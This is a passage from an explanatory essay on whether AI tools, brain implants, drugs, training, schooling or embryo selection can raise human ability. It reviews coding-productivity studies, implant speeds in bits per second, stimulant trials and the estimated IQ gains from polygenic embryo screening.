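The extra code also had to be reviewed. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse changes more often, which suggests that quality had not collapsed, but this measure would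 miss slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. The company had shifted part of the review work from people to automated tools, and nobody tested what the remaining human reviews added.

### From more code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further, to the point where developers release a program. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on an assigned task by themselves. After a developer had adopted all three, the estimated changes were:

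| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage, from seventeen times as much code to 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra units of either are useless without more of the other.

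A simplified version of their model shows how tight a limit 0.25 implies. Suppose a single stage combines code and human effort with equal weight, and both start at 1:

output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. The full model has several stages, and newer agents also take over some of the later ones, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But increasing the output of such a process much further requires speeding up or automating the human part.

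Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps have become more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users take time to find them. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its data exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a far smaller effect. It trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions (short, reusable pieces of code) in the United States and had raised quarterly output by 3.6 percent, with the gains going mainly to senior developers. An average over all developers, including those who barely use AI, will be lower than an estimate for people who adopt agents, so the two figures can't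 be compared directly. The gap is still a reason not to treat a 180 percent rise in commits as the effect of AI on programming in general.

None of these studies tested an AI agent on the same jobs without a programmer. They measure how much the tools help programmers, but can't show whether programmers with the tools outperform AI alone. Still, the shrinking gains in the data from Demirer and colleagues suggest that people still do work that AI has not taken over.

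### What remains when the tool is gone

The evidence so far concerns how people perform while using AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) examines how they perform after it is taken away. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes, then sat an exam without AI.

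During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. Many had asked the chatbot for the answer. The tutor's design prevented this harm by giving hints based on teachers' advice and not giving the answer away, but its users did only about as well in the exam as students without AI.

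Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. The tutor took students through teacher-written material one step at a time. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, usually in less time, judging by tests they took without the tutor's help. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they don't measure how much the students remembered a term later.

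Experienced workers may lose skills as well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the system was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had stopped looking as hard.

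One reply is that none of this matters if the tool is always available. Few people worry that they can't do long division as fast as a calculator, and few would test accountants without spreadsheets. Salomon and colleagues described a view in 1991 that intelligence belongs to the person and tool together. On that view, the exam without AI measures the wrong thing. Many programmers seem to agree. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber.

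The reply works well for a calculator, because its answers don't need checking. It works less well for a machine that makes mistakes, because the person needs some skill of her own to notice them. In the worked example, the machine answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The team gets 885 right if the person chooses correctly in 75 percent of the disagreements where one of them is right. If years of relying on the machine reduce that to 60 percent, the team gets only 834 right, even though she still has the machine.

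## How much can brain implants, drugs, training or schooling add?

Software tools leave their users' brains much as they were. Implants, drugs, electrical stimulation, training and schooling all work on the brain more directly.

### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A surgeon places fine electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where they pick up the spikes of nearby neurons. Implants for paralysed people usually go in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. After a spinal injury, the commands still form there, even though they no longer reach the hand.

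The implant counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into an action. To train the decoder, the user watches a cursor move and tries to move her hand the same way. The program learns which electrodes are busy when she tries to go left or right. In a simple decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum of the counts:

speed = w<sub>1</sub>n<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>n<sub>2</sub> + … + b

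Here n<sub>1</sub> is the count at the first electrode, w<sub>1</sub> is the weight the program has learned for it, and b is a constant. A similar sum gives the vertical speed. Newer decoders use neural networks but do the same job.

A decoder's weights go out of date because electrodes shift and the recorded signals change. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), participants in Neuralink's trials spent about ten minutes a day recalibrating. The company then trained a program on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings to find stable patterns in the changing signals, which cut recalibration to about ten minutes a week for some participants. In one experiment reported in The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, a model built for one participant worked for another with 99 percent of its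 weights unchanged and performed better than the second person's existing decoder. If that holds more widely, Neuralink could send an improvement to all its users at once, though every new user would still need surgery.

Speech implants record signals from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) explains that Neuralink's software turns these signals into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then into words that a computer speaks. Kenneth Shock, who has the paralysing disease ALS, trained the system by saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally imagining them without moving.

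These brain implants detect attempts to move or speak, which is much narrower than reading thoughts. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a word can be active in the brain's language system while the person is still choosing among several words. A device that spoke every active word would be faster, but it would say words its user had not chosen.

### How fast the implants are

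Engineers measure an implant's speed in bits per second. Ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand equally likely options. For tasks in which the user clicks on squares in a grid, researchers commonly use this formula:

bits per second = log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

N is the number of squares. With 900 squares, each correct click adds about 9.8 bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one.

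In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant known as P15 had set a record of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. On a 900-square grid that would be about 69 correct clicks a minute. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company claims that this beats most able-bodied people, and it puts someone using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Chip.pl cautions that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, and that the record comes from Neuralink's own publication. Even allowing for different methods, the result is a large improvement on the 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second that Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives for three people in a 2017 Stanford study.

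Text needs a different calculation because English is predictable. After "th", the next letter is probably "e", so typing it conveys little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use an estimate of about one bit per character. A typist who manages 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces 10 bits per second. The same method puts the main text and speech implants on one scale:

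| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Earlier speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

The BrainGate result comes from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Participants try to move their fingers as if typing, and a language model corrects the decoded letters. The faster participant got 1.6 percent of words wrong, and calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Neuralink's 75 words a minute came from one participant in the first week of use, with an error rate of 5.8 percent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента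 Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Metzger and colleagues had reached 78 words a minute in 2023, but with about a quarter of the words wrong.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. For computer text at eight bits per character, that is 12.5 characters a second, or 150 words a minute at five characters a word (125 counting spaces). Neuralink's speech result is about half that speed, and much slower devices have already let people who can't speak hold conversations. Under Zheng and Meister's method, Vinge's 12.5 characters a second would be only 12.5 bits per second.

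Vinge's other figure, about a million bits per second through the optic nerve, is well within the nerve's capacity. Zheng and Meister put that capacity at up to 100 million bits per second, while *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Getting a machine to supply the signals is much harder. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. Holz and colleagues reported better results in 2025 from an implant that improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 patients with macular degeneration who completed a year. The implant restores some useful sight, but it has only 378 pixels, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

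In *Think Fast*, the implant maker Paradromics advertises a much higher rate of more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times Neuralink's early results. The poster behind the claim, from Paradromics (2026), reports recordings from auditory cortex, which responds to sounds, made before the company's human trial had opened. The test measures how much the device can detect about what the brain is hearing, so it doesn't show that a person could choose and send words at that rate. Jiang argues that extra electrodes help at first, by reducing errors and effort, but help less as the user's own choices become the bottleneck.

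### Would a faster link help a healthy person?

Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating with their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They calculate how many outcomes a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. By this measure, people produce about 10 bits per second when typing, playing video games or doing laboratory movement tasks.

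Slow fingers don't seem to be the main limit on how fast people can convey information. In some Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. If people think at about the speed they can already type or talk, a faster connection would be idle most of the time, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead.

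The figure of 10 bits per second is contested, and the paper's own table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on the method of counting: a study of 17 languages put speech at 39, but a calculation from English words gives about 13. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, which leaves open whether the brain has a faster stream of plans or ideas that nobody has measured. But even if the true limit were 50, a link that carried a million bits per second would not make a person communicate thousands of times faster.

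Another objection is that healthy people already have a good connection to computers. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a screen can send information from the internet into the brain through the eyes, and that keyboards and mice are hard to improve on. To do better than reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to what the person already believes and can do, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of that.

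Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest, replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a low rate of decisions does not make a low-resolution implant good enough. He compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a licence plate. He also argues that people want experiences as well as information. A description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it, and many paralysed people would rather control a robotic arm themselves than tell it to fetch a beer.

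Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* calculates that describing the positions of fourteen groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second takes 14 × log<sub>2</sub>(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This treats every joint as a separate decision. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, and her fingers follow practised movements. The calculation is a good reason to build detailed prosthetic limbs, but it doesn't show that people can think at 465 bits per second.

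Angle's reply is therefore strongest for people who have lost an ability, since a sighted person can already see the Grand Canyon. Even among patients, the benefit depends on what they can still do. The faster of BrainGate's two typists could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and dictation is several times faster than 22 words a minute.

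### Restoring abilities and exceeding them

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026. The trials aim to give control of computers, robotic arms or a synthetic voice to people with paralysis or lost speech. Tesla Mag reports that no health authority has approved any Neuralink device. The cursor record may exceed what most people do with a mouse. If so, it exceeds normal function, but only at pointing, which is a small part of intellectual work.

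An implant might add more by improving thinking than by transmitting thoughts faster. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues tried to improve memory this way in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They recorded the activity that came before successful recall and used it to design a pattern of stimulation for each patient. Memory performance rose by about 35 percent over the patients' baseline. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the patients may have been recovering some lost function. No published trial appears to have shown an implant raising a healthy person's reasoning or memory above normal.

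Neuralink has also connected its speech implant to Grok, an AI agent made by Musk's AI company. One participant tested a prototype at home, giving a silent command that Grok carried out on his computer. A few bits can start a lot of work this way, which could be life-changing for someone who can't move or speak. But a healthy person can say the same command aloud, so the additional ability comes from the agent.

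### Stimulants and electrical stimulation

Drugs are much easier to test on healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of three prescription stimulants in people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 SD overall, with gains of about 0.4 SD in recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness, added 0.12 SD. Dextroamphetamine had no significant effect.

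Gains of this size could matter in a competitive exam, but the studies measured the effect of taking a drug shortly before a test, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of use. They also used simple tasks, such as remembering a list or responding only to certain signals.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three drugs on a harder task. On separate occasions, 40 healthy adults took each drug and a placebo, then tried to solve "knapsack" problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Checking whether a set fits is easy, but finding the best one is hard because choosing one item affects which others will fit.

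People taking the drugs spent longer on the problems and tried more moves, but they chose less valuable items. Their moves were more random, so each one achieved less. Their chance of finding the best answer, about half, did not fall significantly. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. The extra effort could help explain why users often believe these drugs work well. The study had only 40 participants, and results might differ for dull work, where effort matters more than strategy.

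The evidence for electrical stimulation is less consistent. In the most common form, a device sends a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, slightly changing how readily the neurons underneath fire. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Other researchers objected that their way of combining the studies left few results for each comparison.

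Later work with alternating current, timed to match the brain's own rhythms, has been more promising. In 2022 Grover and colleagues stimulated the brains of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days. The participants' recall of word lists improved, and the gain lasted at least a month. This would be useful if other laboratories can repeat it, but older people have more lost memory to recover than young people, and remembering words is very different from reasoning better in general.

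### Brain training

Working memory holds information while a person uses it, for example when adding two numbers in her head. People with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, so researchers hoped that training working memory would improve reasoning.

In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues trained volunteers on a task in which they watched a square move around a screen while listening to letters, and responded when the square's position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After 8 to 19 days of training, the volunteers scored higher on reasoning problems, and those who trained longer gained more. This suggested that a few weeks of practice could improve reasoning in general.

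The result has not held up well. In 2013, Redick and colleagues gave people 20 sessions of the same training and compared them with one group that practised a different task and another that did nothing. The trained group became much better at the memory task but no better on any of the tests of reasoning or other abilities. When Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 145 comparisons in 2016, the effect on reasoning was close to zero in studies that gave the control group something else to practise.

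Expecting to improve may explain some of the early gains. In 2016 Foroughi and colleagues recruited one group with a flyer saying that brain training could raise intelligence, and another with a flyer offering course credit. Both groups did the same hour of training, too little to have a real effect. The first group's scores rose by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the second group's did not change.

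### What a year of school adds

Schooling has much better evidence of a lasting gain. People who stay in school longer score higher on IQ tests, but that could be because children with higher scores stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, collected studies of more than 600,000 people that used three ways around this problem:

| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
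|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who had different amounts of schooling | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a law made everyone stay in school longer | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points |

Comparing people with equal earlier scores could still mislead if those who stayed in school longer were more ambitious or had richer parents. Studies of changes in schooling law avoid much of this problem, because a new law affects whole age groups whatever their ambitions. The largest estimate comes from children who were tested while still at school, so part of that gain may fade. One to five points per year of schooling is therefore a fair range, and the effects lasted into old age in the studies that had data on older people.

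The gains from extra years of schooling may not add up indefinitely. At 3.4 points a year, the average across all the studies, an average person would need 26 extra years to gain the six SDs required to pass the most intelligent unaided person alive, and would be in their forties by then. Nobody has shown that the 26th year would add as much as the first.

It is also unclear how general the improvement is. Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and further tests at about 70. Their results best fit a model in which schooling improved particular skills directly, without raising general ability. But a large set of particular skills is still valuable. An engineer who knows calculus can solve problems that someone with the same IQ but no calculus can't.

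### The rise and fall of test scores

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Test makers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so the rise appears only when researchers compare scores on the same scale.

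Over 104 years this comes to 29 points, nearly two standard deviations. If the whole gain were in real intelligence, about one person in seven in 2013 would have matched the top one in 740 from 1909. The average person in 1909 would have scored about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the level at which doctors consider diagnosing intellectual disability. Neither result seems believable, since people in 1909 ran farms, railways and governments without obvious difficulty.

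Flynn thought that people had learned to think in ways that raise test scores. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The expected answer is that both are mammals. Schools and office work taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases, and scores rose fastest on puzzles that depend on these habits. Scores on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge rose only about half as fast. In 2004 Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of test results and found that a rise in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure could not fully explain the gains. Equal scores from different generations therefore don't necessarily mean equal ability.

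The gains still matter, because abstract reasoning is useful outside tests. Better food, fewer childhood infections and more schooling probably raised real abilities as well. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributed to the rise, and the answer may differ between countries.

In some countries scores have since fallen. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the tests that young Norwegian men take before military service. Scores rose until the men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, who share parents. The decline therefore can't result mainly from immigration or from less intelligent couples having more children, since neither would make a younger brother score lower than an older one. Changes in schools, reading habits or screen use are possible causes, but the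 study could not determine which mattered.

Dworak, Revelle and Condon found in 2023 that among adults in the United States who took an online test, scores for verbal reasoning and for completing patterns and series had fallen between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating shapes had recently risen. The participants were volunteers, so the kind of person taking the test may have changed. Still, a single general ability could not easily rise and fall at once, which is another reason to treat changes in average scores as a mixture of ability, practice and habit.

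### Why easy gains are rare

The small effects of drugs and stimulation fit an argument from evolution. Tsvi, a writer on the forum LessWrong who wants to make people much more intelligent, calls it "Algernon's law", after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after surgery and then loses its gains. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without any drawback, and smarter people left more descendants, a mutation with that effect would probably have arisen and spread to everyone. If that hasn't happened, either the change has a drawback or evolution had no way to produce it. The argument probably applies to a pill that slightly raises the level of a natural brain chemical, because a mutation could easily have done the same.

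A reply to Tsvi's post objects that this treats evolution as finished. A useful change takes many generations to spread, and people may still have been getting smarter when civilisation began.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) turned the argument into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They recommend asking why people have not already evolved an enhancement before trying it, and they describe three kinds of good answer.

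Some of the drawbacks that once limited the human brain no longer matter. The brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. For most of human history, a person whose brain used more energy could have starved in a bad winter, but someone with a supermarket nearby could easily get the extra calories. Head size was also limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and caesarean sections have relaxed that limit.

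People may also want traits that evolution does not favour. Natural selection spreads traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make anyone happier or better at mathematics. A change that helped a person spend ten years on a hard proof might have been an evolutionary disadvantage if it left her less interested in having children, but she might still want it.

Evolution could not make some improvements. It can't build a silicon chip, and it can't go through a stage that leaves organisms worse off to reach a better one later. It may also have had too little time, because reading and abstract reasoning have been an advantage for only a few thousand years, and for most families much less.

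Implants have the strongest explanation for why evolution did not already provide their benefits, since no mutation could have connected a brain to a computer. The evolutionary argument therefore gives no reason to expect implants to fail, and their limits have to come from surgery, engineering and the speed at which people think. The argument does not count against schooling either, because schooling teaches knowledge that no genome contains. The explanation for stimulants is weaker. At best, they make people concentrate on dull tasks for longer than was ever useful to a hunter, which is close to what the experiments found.

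## How much could genetic selection or editing add, and how soon?

The evolutionary argument is much weaker against enhancement that uses genetic differences already existing between people. People differ by a single DNA letter at thousands of places in the genome, and many of these variants raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount. The effects are too small for natural selection to have spread the better version of each to everyone, so every person carries a mixture. Genetic enhancement would give a person more of the better versions, through embryo selection or DNA editing.

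### How a polygenic score works

Researchers start with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimates how strongly each variant goes with a trait. The score of a person or an embryo is then a weighted sum:

score = b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Here x<sub>1</sub> is the number of copies of the first variant (zero, one or two) and b<sub>1</sub> is its estimated effect. A score may include millions of variants. R² is the share of the variation between people that the score accounts for.

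*Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, uses height to show how much a genetic score can narrow a prediction. About 95 percent of men fall within a 12-inch range. A score with an R² of 50 percent, far better than any score for intelligence, would narrow the range for one man to about 8 inches.

A score can also predict differences between strangers for reasons other than the direct effects of their genes. If a variant is common in towns with good schools, it will correlate with high test scores even if it does nothing in the brain. Parents' genes can also affect the home they provide, which affects the child.

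Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. Siblings share a home and a family history, and each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. If a score predicts which sibling will do better, the DNA itself is probably responsible. Embryos from one couple are also siblings, so this is the prediction parents would be paying for.

According to UC Davis, Emily Merchant, a historian of science there, puts the R² of the latest genetic score for years of schooling at about 15 percent among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. Disease scores seem to hold up better within families. Herasight tested its scores for 17 diseases this way, and all but the osteoporosis score kept their predictive power. That is a good test, but it did not cover intelligence, and Herasight has a commercial interest in the result.

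### What choosing an embryo adds

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and grow the embryos for several days. For embryo selection, they also take a few cells from each embryo so that a laboratory can read its DNA. A company calculates polygenic scores, and the parents decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Selection does not change the DNA. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the announcement of the first baby chosen by polygenic score to 2021.

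The expected gain follows from three facts:

- In the whole population, predictions from a score have an SD of 15 × √R² IQ points.
- Siblings have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The SD is the square root of the variance, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have an SD smaller by a factor of √2.
- The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies a known number of SDs above the average. Call that number m. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

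Multiplying these gives

gain = m × 15 × √R² / √2

The R² used here should be the one that remains when siblings are compared. In 2019 the best polygenic scores for intelligence had an R² of about 5 percent. Nucleus Genomics, a company in New York, claims 19 percent for the model it announced in September 2026. At 19 percent, the SD among embryos would be 15 × √0.19 / √2, or 4.6 points, and the best of ten embryos would beat the average by 1.54 × 4.6, or 7.1 points.

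| Usable embryos | m | Gain with a 2019 score (5%) | Gain with Nucleus's claimed score (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The 2019 column is close to the estimate that Karavani and colleagues published that year in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. Using simulated embryos, they found a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and about 3 with ten. They also tested a score for height, which is much easier to predict than intelligence, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the average of the siblings.

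Nucleus advertises a much bigger number. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the new model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker reports that the company's white paper defines its figure of 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) describes it the same way. The formula gives a gap of 14.2 points, twice 7.1, because the lowest embryo should be as far below the average as the highest is above it.

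But parents who ignored the score would in effect pick an embryo at random, not transfer the lowest-scoring one every time. The fair comparison is with a random pick, and choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead gains about 7 points on average with ten embryos and about 5 with five. The white paper gives these figures too.

### What to subtract

Not every transfer leads to a birth. If each has a 50% chance of success and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds, the child will often come from the second- or third-ranked embryo. The expected gain then falls from 7.1 points to 5.2 with ten embryos, from 5.4 to 3.0 with five, and to less than one point with two. Many IVF cycles, particularly for older women, produce too few embryos for a ranking to matter much.

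Ancestry can reduce the gain further. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. In 2019 Martin and colleagues found that scores built mainly on European data were about half as accurate, measured by R², in people of East Asian ancestry and about 78 percent less accurate in people of African ancestry. If Nucleus's score loses as much accuracy, the gain from ten embryos would be about 5 points for an East Asian couple and a little over 3 for a couple of African ancestry, before accounting for failed transfers.

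The 19 percent also includes an adjustment for the test's unreliability. The Biobank test has 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and in 2016 Lyall and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.65 between people's results on separate occasions. With that reliability, the unadjusted R² would be about 12 percent, and the best of ten embryos would gain 5.7 points on the test itself. The adjustment is legitimate if the noise is only luck on the day, since luck doesn't change a person's underlying ability. But it doesn't make two minutes of word and number puzzles a broad measure of intelligence.

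For a couple of European ancestry with five usable embryos, a reasonable estimate of the gain is about 3 points, if the company's accuracy claim is right. That is comparable to the average effect of methylphenidate in a laboratory or of a year or two of school, and unlike the drug's effect, it would last.

Selection that raises IQ on average could still disappoint individual couples. Siblings' IQs typically vary around the family average with an SD of about 11 points, and a genetic score with an R² of 19 percent leaves most of that variation unexplained. A child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would still have roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below the average expected for that couple's children. With two embryos, the score would pick the one with the higher eventual IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

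### The rulings on Nucleus and on embryo screening

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. According to Freedom Bunker, NAD found that the company had not shown that its scores could reliably pick out the embryo with the highest IQ from several, which is a stronger claim than a modest average gain. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) adds that NAD also objected to the claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal.

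The decision came a week before Sadeghi announced the new model, so it did not evaluate the 19 percent figure. A higher R² would not fully address the concerns behind the decision either, because selecting embryos by score can raise average intelligence and still usually miss the smartest of ten.

Herasight had criticised Nucleus's older disease scores on different grounds. It examined five customer reports and found, for example, an ADHD score based on 12 variants and a Parkinson's score based on 50, whereas a competitive score uses millions. It also found that another competitor, Genomic Prediction, had calculated its advertised benefits as if customers were choosing among unrelated people. That inflated the reduction in diabetes risk from about 27 percent to 38 percent, a factor of about 1.4, which is the √2 in the formula.

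The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the leading professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, rejects all clinical use for now. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) calls the technology "nascent and unproven" even for disease, and recommends using it only in research supervised by an ethics board. The paper does not discuss selection for intelligence, which it considers outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It is strong evidence of professional opposition, but it gives no estimate to compare with the 7 points.

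Nobody has yet measured the gain from genetic selection in children. A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, notes that most data on polygenic screening come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Tests on adult siblings are a good substitute, but they can't show how well a score built on people born in the 1940s and 1950s will predict the abilities of children born now.

### More embryos and repeated selection

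Better scores alone would not add much more. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variation in cognitive ability. Capturing all of it would raise R² to about 31 percent and the gain from selecting among ten embryos to 9 points. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had separately calculated the same upper bound in *Embryo selection*. Rare variants, which these scores mostly miss, could raise the limit somewhat.

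More embryos would help, but with steeply diminishing returns. With Nucleus's claimed score, the best of 100 embryos would beat the average by 11.6 points and the best of 1,000 by 15. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed a way around this in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They called it iterated embryo selection:

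1. Create a batch of embryos, read their DNA and pick the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make a new batch.
4. Repeat, and transfer an embryo to a womb only after the last round.

Each round of selection is equivalent to one human generation, and they thought a round might take six months or less. Assuming a nearly ideal genetic score, with an SD of 7.5 IQ points among sibling embryos, choosing the best of ten embryos once would add 11.5 points, five rounds would add up to 65, and ten rounds up to 130. With the score that Nucleus claims, five rounds would add at most about 36. The figures for repeated rounds are upper limits because each round leaves less genetic variation for the next.

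Repeating the process creates problems that selecting once does not. Embryos from one couple are siblings, so crossing them would be inbreeding, which brings out harmful recessive mutations. Avoiding this requires several unrelated donors. With eight donors, each would contribute an eighth of the child's DNA on average, which most couples would probably not accept. Each round also shuffles the DNA, gradually separating the markers used in the score from the variants that cause the effects. Because no child grows up between rounds, nobody can check whether the score still works.

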